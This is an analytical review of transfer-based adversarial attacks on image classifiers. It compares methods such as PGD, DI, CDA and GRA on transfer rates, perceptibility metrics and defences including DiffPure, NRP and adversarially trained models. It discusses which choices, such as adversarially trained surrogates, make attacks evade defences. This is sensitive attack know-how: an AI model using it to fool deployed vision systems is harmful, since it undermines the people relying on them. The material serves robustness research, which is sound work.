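DiffPure adds random noise to an incoming image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, aiming to remove any adversarial change along with it. Its developers reported that it worked better than adversarial training when attackers had full access. It stopped most of DI's images, but CDA fooled it 62.0% of the time and RFA 69.4%, even though neither method used knowledge of the defence.

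NRP, a network trained to remove adversarial changes, has the opposite weakness, letting through 81.4% of DI's images but only 3.9% of CDA's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the kind of change each defence learned to remove. DiffPure works with fine random noise and misses the coarse patterns that CDA and RFA produce, while NRP was trained on coarse patterns and misses fine ones. A researcher who tested only one defence could therefore rank DI far above or far below CDA, depending on which defence they chose.

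The researchers conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, which seems right at 16/255. They also ran the attacks at 8/255, but only on undefended models, and CDA's success rate on DenseNet-121 dropped from 99.2% to 45.4%. DiffPure might hold up much better at that smaller budget.

Some of the other figures should be read with caution. NRP mislabelled 9.8% of the unaltered photographs but only 3.9% of CDA's images, so the attack seems to have made the photographs easier to classify. Plain PGD succeeded 100% of the time against two of the three preprocessing defences, a higher rate than on any undefended target. Those defences were presumably protecting the surrogate itself, in which case the results don't measure transfer. The rates for Google's service come from only 100 images per method, and any change in the top label counted as a success. For SGM on DenseNet-121, the paper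 gives 90.3% in one table and 79.1% in another.

Networks trained against L-infinity attacks resisted nearly every method except RFA, which uses a surrogate trained in the same way.

### Five measures of visibility

All the images stayed within 16/255, and the researchers compared them with the originals using five measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is essentially RMSE on a logarithmic scale:

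PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 ÷ RMSE).

Higher is better. ΔE is a standard measure of how different two colours look to people, and lower is better. The other metrics are SSIM, LPIPS and FID.

| Attack method | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| FIA | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
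| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| GAPF | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 0.250 | 215.2 |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |
| BIA | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.400 | 230.5 |

Counting the two versions of RFA separately gives 24 rows of transfer attacks, each compared with PGD on five metrics, for 120 comparisons. PGD scores better in 118 of them, and the two exceptions are RFA's SSIM scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current transfer attacks sacrifice imperceptibility, which may conflict with transferability.

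The sacrifice varies a lot. DI scores nearly the same as PGD on four of the five measures, but its transfer rate on DenseNet-121 is 99.0%, compared with 79.6% for PGD. Both have a PSNR corresponding to an RMSE of about 10, so a larger L2 distance can't explain DI's advantage. MI has a larger RMSE, about 14.6, but transfers less well than DI. The 2021 finding seems to hold better for momentum than for transfer attacks in general.

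DI is clearly worse than PGD only on FID, where its score is almost twice as high. Across all 25 rows, the rank correlation between transfer to Inception-v3 and visibility is +0.75 when visibility is measured by FID, +0.40 by PSNR and only +0.24 by LPIPS. FID uses Inception-v3's own features, so it partly measures transfer. The apparent conflict between transfer and visibility is therefore strongest under FID, the measure least able to separate the two. CDA's FID of 1,098.6 may also have a misplaced decimal point, since halving the limit reduces it to 75.6.

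The researchers checked these scores against people's judgments. For each of ten photographs, they paired each attack method's version with itself and with every other method's version, which gave 300 pairs per photograph and 3,000 in all. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial images chose the version with the higher visual quality or marked the two as similar. They rated images from the generative methods worst, which matched the automated scores. They also judged two methods similar more often when the methods belonged to the same family.

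Ten photographs are enough to identify a clearly inferior family but not to rank close competitors. If each pair of images was judged once, any two methods were compared only ten times, and a given method would win at least seven of those comparisons by chance about one time in six. The students compared altered images only with other altered images, so their choices don't show whether anyone would notice the changes.

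### Comparing at equal success

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the measurements but reject the conclusion. They argue that the conflict between transfer and visibility results from giving every attack method the same budget. A stronger method can reach a given success rate with a smaller budget, which makes the change harder to see.

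Suppose there are two attack methods, a weak one called A and a strong one called B. A researcher runs each at three budgets and measures visibility by LPIPS, where lower is better:

| Budget | A: success rate | A: LPIPS | B: success rate | B: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 10% | 0.03 | 40% | 0.05 |
| 8/255 | 20% | 0.07 | 65% | 0.12 |
| 16/255 | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.26 |

B is the better choice for a 40% success rate. It succeeds on 40% of images with a budget of 4/255 and an LPIPS of 0.05, while A needs a budget of 16/255 and has an LPIPS of 0.16. The rows seem to show a trade-off because B succeeds more often but looks worse in each one.

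One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. B at 4/255 dominates A at both 8/255 and 16/255. The results that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of all three B results and A at 4/255. A's result at 4/255 stays on the frontier only because the researcher didn't try B at a smaller budget.

Dai and colleagues traced such curves for five attack methods, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and 1,000 photographs. They used nine quality measures. Six compare the altered image with its original, NIQE and CLIP-IQA judge it alone, and FID compares whole sets. At the usual 16/255, they also report results for two further methods, GRA and MDCSMI:

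| Attack method | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 26.9 | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 25.6 | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 26.9 | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 26.6 | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

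PGD has the best PSNR, LPIPS and FID, as Zhao and colleagues found, but it succeeds on only 32% of images. According to the curves, stronger methods reach the same success rate at much smaller budgets, where they beat PGD on the reported quality measures.

The paper reports that MI-FGSM, the method called MI above, needs a budget of 22/255 to reach a success rate near 50%. This is more than three times the 6/255 that MDCSMEF needs.

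Even at a fixed budget, a higher success rate doesn't always mean worse image quality. From MI-FGSM to MDCSMEF, the success rate nearly doubles while PSNR, LPIPS and NIQE all improve. OPS, the strongest method, has a better NIQE than PGD. Only FID worsens exactly in the order of success, which again suggests that it partly measures transfer.

DIM is another name for DI, but here its LPIPS is 0.296, compared with 0.155 for PGD. Zhao and colleagues, who reduced each method to its core idea, found almost no difference between the two. Dai and colleagues call PGD their baseline without momentum, so their DIM presumably includes momentum. If so, most of DIM's added visible distortion comes from momentum rather than from resizing the image.

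### Testing the reply on other data

The results at 8/255 from Zhao and colleagues allow an independent check, because we can compare a strong method at half the budget with PGD at the full budget. The first four columns are transfer rates in percent.

| Attack method and budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 16/255 | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 28.1 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
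| DI at 8/255 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 46.4 | 20.7 | 33.4 | 0.062 | 35.8 |

DI transfers better than PGD to three of the four targets, nearly ties on the fourth, and has far better PSNR and LPIPS, though its FID is slightly worse. Of the 24 transfer attacks, counting both versions of RFA, nine have a higher average transfer rate at 8/255 than PGD has at 16/255. All nine also score better on PSNR, SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS, but only TI scores better on FID too. These results strongly support the reply.

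The method that is strongest at one budget can have the worse curve at lower success rates, as CDA appears to. At 16/255, CDA has the highest average transfer rate of all the methods, about 95%. At 8/255, its average drops to 41%, and it ranks 20th of the 25 rows. PGD averages 36% at 8/255 and 54% at 16/255. Linear interpolation between those two results gives PGD an LPIPS of about 0.09 at a 41% success rate, compared with 0.103 for CDA. By the same rough estimate, CDA looks worse than PGD on all five measures at equal success rates. Dai and colleagues tested only iterative methods and no generative ones.

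Their success rates aren't pure transfer rates either, because each is an average over eight models: seven targets and the surrogate, ResNet-50. If every PGD image fooled the surrogate, an overall rate of 32% means a transfer rate of only (8 × 32 − 100) ÷ 7, or about 22%. A stronger method that reaches 32% on a small budget may fool the surrogate less often. If 80% of its images fooled the surrogate, its transfer rate would be about 25%. Two methods with equal averages can thus differ in transfer, though in this example the average overstates PGD's transfer rate by more, so the reply would still hold.

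Dai and colleagues used ten iterations for every method, which may also bias the results. In the earlier comparison, ten were enough for gradient stabilisation but too few for the other iterative families, so some of the weaker curves might improve with more iterations.

The paper also proposes its own method, ST, which changes the update step of an existing attack to reduce the number of pixels that end up at the limit. Adding ST to MI-FGSM at 16/255 raises the success rate from 42.9% to 44.2% and lowers LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose ST's strength separately for each attack to get the best quality scores on the same 1,000 photographs they used for evaluation. This doesn't affect the comparison of the existing methods. The better PSNR with ST corresponds to a fall in RMSE from about 11.5 to 8.6, so in this case transfer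 improved slightly while L2 distance fell.

Comparing curves still requires choosing a quality measure, and a method can dominate on LPIPS but not on FID. Reporting nine measures shows where they disagree but not which one to trust. Dai and colleagues had no human raters, which they name as a limitation. Raters might find no difference at the lowest budgets, since volunteers in the portrait study described earlier did no better than chance at 4/255. One method's LPIPS lead over another at 2/255 may not matter in practice, but the difference between 6/255 and 22/255 probably does.

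### Ranking by area under different conditions

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) had already used curves to rank attack methods in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split eight known methods into interchangeable components, such as the loss and the step rule, and recombined them into 576 methods. For each one, they plotted the attacked model's accuracy against the budget used. The lowest accuracy across all methods at each budget forms a lower boundary, and a method's score is the area between its curve and this boundary. A method that was best at every budget would score 0, but none of the 576 did.

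Comparing attacks at a single point on their curves can mislead. On MNIST, DeepFool and FAB both reduced the model's accuracy steeply with almost no change to the images, but neither brought it below 1%. They ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 by the L2 budget needed to get below 1%, although their curves were among the best.

Ranking methods by area has its own bias, because it favors those that do fairly well at every budget over one that excels only at small budgets. Sheatsley and colleagues measured budgets by Lp distance, adding computing time in some tests, but did not account for how the images looked. They also attacked each model directly and left transfer to future work.

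Their rankings depended heavily on the conditions. Under L-infinity, the ranking on MNIST carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The ranking on CIFAR-10 didn't match the ranking on any of the other six datasets under any norm. Rankings under L0 had little in common with those under L-infinity. Adversarial training could also overturn the order. With L2 distance as the budget, the ten best methods on an ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one.

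## Transfer to adversarially trained models in a 2026 benchmark

Attacking a model through a surrogate is harder than attacking it directly, especially if the model is adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues tested one such model in their 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks. By their figures, an attack that fools an ordinary network on 85% of images may fool the adversarially trained one on 50%, and that model would probably have misclassified most of those images without any attack.

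### Why an adversarially trained target is harder to fool

Two ordinary networks trained on the same photographs tend to rely on many of the same details, including fine textures that a person would ignore, so changing those details can mislead both. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such details. If an attack method still raises the error of an adversarially trained network, its changes probably disturb something more basic to the picture. That is better evidence of a general weakness than another success on an ordinary network, or than AIGENT's test, in which the target was the attacked network itself after retraining.

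All this assumes that adversarial training made the target more robust and did not merely mask its gradients.

### Networks that hide their gradients

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested an Inception v3 network that earlier researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a limit of 16/256. The training used a single-step attack, a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the same attack directly on this network, it misclassified 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. When they made the images on another network, Inception v4, the adversarially trained network's error rate rose to 36.3%. As with the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, images made on another network caused more errors than a direct attack.

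Adversarial training trains a network to have a low loss on the images that the attack produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust or by having gradients that mislead the attack. For example, brightening a pixel by one step might lower the loss slightly, while brightening it further raises the loss steeply. The gradient at the original image then points towards darkening the pixel, so FGSM darkens it by 16 steps and misses the steep climb. The gradient of a surrogate without this small dip points towards brightening the pixel, so an image made on the surrogate succeeds against the network.

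Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of sharp curvature around the images. The gradients were larger on average than those of the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed the wrong way. When the researchers used half of the budget for a step in a random direction before computing the gradient, the error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, whereas two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial training images from other networks that stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken an attack that someone computed elsewhere. These are error rates for three versions of Inception v3, where the last column gives the worst result from 20 transferred attacks:

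| Training | Unmodified images | Direct single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial, own images only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial, three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Someone who ran only the direct single-step attack would choose the second network, although the third resists transferred images better. Ensemble training did not make the network robust in general, since direct attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still worked about as well as before. A model trained this way is a reasonable target for a transfer test, but resisting transferred images doesn't show that it would resist an attacker with full access.

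### What the benchmark ran

Wang and colleagues sorted the attack methods into six families, and their results for untargeted attacks fill 105 rows. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and ten iterations. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, though some methods need a vision transformer, several surrogates or a specially trained one. They tested every method on eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50, and on five defences. The defences were the adversarially trained model, a denoising network (HGD), randomised smoothing (RS), NRP and DiffPure. RS classifies noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. NRP and DiffPure failed on opposite kinds of pattern in the earlier comparison of 23 attacks.

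VGG-16 serves here as the ordinary target. The table gives the percentage of images that each target mislabelled:

| Attack method | Family | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Gradient-based | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Gradient-based | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| RAP | Gradient-based | 87.8 | 42.9 |
| GRA | Gradient-based | 84.6 | 49.7 |
| BSR | Input transformation | 96.8 | 44.8 |
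| MFI | Input transformation | 84.6 | 49.4 |
| OPS | Input transformation | 98.8 | 60.9 |
| LTP | Generation-based | 99.8 | 41.1 |
| DiffAttack | Generation-based | 51.3 | 45.7 |
| DRA | Model-related | 96.8 | 70.8 |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD, and GRA corrects each gradient using the average gradient at points around the image. Switching from I-FGSM to GRA raises the error by 48 percentage points on VGG-16 but by only 10 on the adversarially trained model.

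The two targets still rank most attack methods similarly. These are the rank correlations between the two columns within each family, leaving out the ensemble attacks, which use VGG-16 as one of their surrogates:

| Family | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 27 | +0.94 |
| Input transformation | 19 | +0.82 |
| New loss functions | 17 | about +0.8 |
| Model-related, convolutional surrogate | 17 | +0.66 |
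| Model-related, transformer surrogate | 10 | +0.67 |
| Generation-based | 7 | −0.29 |

The ranking of gradient-based methods on the adversarially trained model seems similar to the ranking on VGG-16, but the top places change. GRA and a similar method, GAA, tie for seventh on VGG-16 and take the first two places on the adversarially trained model, while RAP drops from fourth to tenth. Among the input transformations, BSR falls from third to ninth, and MFI, which mixes fine detail from other photographs into the image, rises from eleventh to third.

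Lower in the ranking, the order means very little. Fourteen of the 27 gradient-based methods score between 39.7% and 41.2% on the adversarially trained model, a spread of 15 images out of 1,000. If two methods have different outcomes on 40 images, chance could easily put one ahead by six. On VGG-16, the same fourteen methods range from 36.5% to 72.6%.

The generation-based methods rank differently on the two targets. LTP, which trains a network to produce changes, fools VGG-16 almost every time but comes second to last in its family on the adversarially trained model. DiffAttack comes last on VGG-16 and first on the adversarially trained model. Seven methods are too few to establish that the ranking reverses, and DiffAttack may have an advantage. It normally works without a pixel limit, so it could make larger changes than its competitors if the researchers didn't clip its images to 16/255.

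Wang and colleagues warn that results on ordinary networks don't always match results on defended ones, and recommend testing on both. They also ask researchers to save adversarial images in an ordinary image format before testing, because several studies fed the target model unrounded values that such a file can't store. They want papers to report computing time as well, because ten iterations take far longer for a method that computes gradients on many copies of an image at every step.

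### Errors that the attack did not cause

I-FGSM appears to fool the adversarially trained model (39.7%) more often than it fools VGG-16 (36.5%). This is probably because the benchmark counts every image that the target mislabels, including those it would have mislabelled without the attack. Adversarial training is unlikely to have made the network easier to fool with such a weak attack.

The adversarially trained model is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which has two published versions. The version trained with a budget of 2/255 mislabels 39.10% of unmodified photographs, and the version trained with 4/255 mislabels 44.55%. The benchmark paper doesn't specify which version it used or how often that version erred on the 1,000 photographs before the attacks.

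The clean error on these photographs can't be 44.6%, because most attack methods produced lower errors. This doesn't rule out the second version, because the benchmark's photographs seem to be easier than average. The denoising defence had an error of only 1.4% under one attack method, ADA, so it must label nearly all the unmodified photographs correctly. On the adversarially trained model, several weak attacks produced errors between 39% and 40%, which suggests a clean error in the high thirties. The 39.1% that Wong and colleagues measured for the first version is a reasonable working value.

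Write e₀ for the clean error and e₁ for the error after the attack. One correction subtracts the clean error:

rise in error = e₁ − e₀.

The other counts only images that the target first got right:

corrected transfer rate = (e₁ − e₀) ÷ (1 − e₀).

| Attack method | Reported | Rise in error | Corrected transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 0.6 points | 1.0% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 10.6 points | 17.4% |
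| OPS | 60.9% | 21.8 points | 35.8% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 31.7 points | 52.1% |

These values depend on the assumed clean error. If it were 35%, GRA's corrected rate would be 22.6% and I-FGSM's 7.2%. The corrected rates therefore do not reliably show that GRA is seventeen times as effective as I-FGSM, but the ten-point gap between their uncorrected rates does not depend on the clean error.

The second formula also assumes that an attack never corrects a wrong label, which can happen. ADA's error rate of 38.4% is below the assumed clean error of 39.1%, so either ADA corrected more labels than it made wrong or the clean error is lower than assumed. Suppose the target mislabels 391 of 1,000 photographs, and an attack corrects 20 of them but causes errors on 126 of the other 609. The final error is 49.7%, the same as GRA's, but the true transfer rate is 126 ÷ 609, or 20.7%, while the formula gives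 17.4%. Results for individual images are needed to determine how many labels an attack corrected.

Neither formula changes the ranking of attack methods on a single target, but both affect comparisons between targets. VGG-16 probably mislabels some of the unmodified photographs, but it is unlikely to mislabel more than the 36.5% it gets wrong under I-FGSM. Even if its clean error were that high, GRA would fool it on 76% of the remaining images, compared with 17% for the adversarially trained model. The reported rates of 84.6% and 49.7% therefore understate the difference between these targets.

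Targeted attacks help separate an attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors, because a model that mislabels an unaltered photograph will rarely assign the particular wrong label the attacker wants. In 24 of the benchmark's 25 rows of targeted results, the success rate on the adversarially trained model is at most 0.3%. L2T, for example, produces the attacker's label on 80.5% of images with VGG-16 but on only 0.2% with the adversarially trained model. The remaining row gives OPS a rate of 45.2%, more than twice its rate on VGG-16. OPS also has rates of 36% to 70% on the other four defences. These look like untargeted rates entered in the wrong table, though that is a guess.

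The model resists transferred images far better than direct attacks. When Wong and colleagues attacked their first version directly with PGD at 2/255, its error rose from 39.1% to 56.6%. GRA, with eight times the budget but no access to the model, produced an error of only 49.7% in the benchmark. Harmful changes may still exist within the budget when a transfer attack barely raises the error, because an attack built on a surrogate can miss them.

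### How the target's training changes the result

Wong and colleagues trained their model with FGSM, the kind of single-step attack that had led the Inception network to hide its gradients, but added a random starting point for each image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without the random start classified 85% of unaltered images correctly but none of those altered by PGD, a sudden collapse they call catastrophic overfitting. With the random start, accuracy on the altered images was 44%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the random start only postpones the collapse. At a slightly larger step size, training on CIFAR-10 still worked with a budget of 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy under attack at 10/255. The ImageNet versions, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, held up against 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, so there is no sign that they hide their gradients.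 A target trained the same way with a larger budget would need that check before being used in a transfer test.

The training budget also changes the clean error. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with free adversarial training, another fast procedure. Its accuracy on unmodified photographs was 68.37% at a budget of 2/255, 63.42% at 4/255 and 52.09% at 8/255. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have an apparent transfer rate of 32%, 37% or 48%, depending on the target model.

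Robustness can also be limited to the type of change used in training. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of change, each at six or seven sizes. Three types had a limit on L1, L2 or L-infinity distance, one changed the values that JPEG compression stores, and one, called elastic, bent the picture by shifting its pixels. They attacked each network directly with all 32 combinations of type and size. Training against strong elastic changes generally helped against strong elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against every other type. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others.

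The study used direct, targeted attacks, so it shows how robustness carries over between types of change, not how images carry over between models. Still, an attack that bends or recolours objects would probably look stronger against a model trained only on L-infinity changes than against one trained on changes like its own. Because the benchmark includes only one adversarially trained model, its results can't distinguish a generally effective attack from one that the model's training happened not to cover. Kang and colleagues also show that the choice of sizes can mislead, since the L1 and elastic attacks seemed stronger when they deliberately picked unequal ranges than in the full results.

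Differences in architecture remain even if researchers train every network in the same way. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. These are two of them, attacked with the same images from an ordinary DenseNet-121:

| Target | Clean error | Error after attack | Rise in error | Corrected transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
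| MobileNetV3-Large | 42.9% | 55.4% | 12.6 points | 22.0% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 31.9% | 45.5% | 13.7 points | 20.0% |

MobileNetV3's raw error rate under attack is ten points higher than ViT's, but most of that gap existed before the attack. Subtracting each model's clean error makes ViT appear slightly more vulnerable, while counting only the images each model first classified correctly makes MobileNetV3 appear more vulnerable by two points. The two corrections disagree because MobileNetV3 had fewer correct labels to lose. The second is better for measuring how easily an attack can change a correct answer, and the first for measuring how many errors the attack would add in use.

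### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when an attacker uses an adversarially trained network as the surrogate. They chose four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. On every surrogate they altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 16/255. Their attack method, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), adds up gradients from 20 copies of the image that run from nearly black to full brightness. The table averages 32 pairs of surrogate and target in each row:

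| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Corrected transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Adversarially trained models resist images from ordinary surrogates well, but they are the easiest targets for images from adversarially trained surrogates. In all 32 pairings with an adversarially trained target, the adversarially trained surrogate produced more effective attacks than the ordinary version of the same architecture. With ordinary targets, it did so in 27 of 32 pairings. Most of the five exceptions involve closely related architectures, such as EfficientNet-B0 attacking the larger EfficientNet-B7, where the ordinary surrogate already shares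 most of the target's weaknesses.

Awad and colleagues looked for the reason by mapping which pixels influence a network's answer. In an ostrich picture, an ordinary DenseNet-121 reacted to feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version reacted to the head, body and legs. An attack on a surrogate that depends on the animal's parts would alter those parts, and other networks probably depend on them too. This explanation is plausible, but a handful of example pictures can't establish it. Architecture also matters. Images from the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained ViT-Base to 6.9%, while those from the three convolutional surrogates left it between 16.8% and 21.5%.

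Changing the surrogate, but not the attack method, raises MIG's error rate on adversarially trained targets by 35 points, from 52% to 87%. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, all 27 gradient-based methods lie within 10 points of each other on the adversarially trained model. When two papers use different surrogates, a difference in results that comes from the surrogates could easily be mistaken for a difference between the methods.

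DRA, the benchmark's strongest method against the adversarially trained model, shows the same problem. It fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that the network's gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. The benchmark normally runs model-related methods on top of MI-FGSM, so DRA is essentially MI-FGSM with a different surrogate. Changing the surrogate raises the error on the adversarially trained model from 40.6% to 70.8%, whereas replacing MI-FGSM with GRA on the original surrogate raises it only to 49.7%. DRA produces a good surrogate, but its result doesn't show that MI-FGSM uses gradients better than GRA. Testing that would require running both on DRA's surrogate.

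Awad and colleagues trained all their surrogates with the same small budget and used one attack method for the transfer tests, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere. They also measured only accuracy, not how visible the changes were. Some of the extra transfer may come from larger changes within the same L-infinity budget, as RFA's poor PSNR in the earlier comparison suggests.
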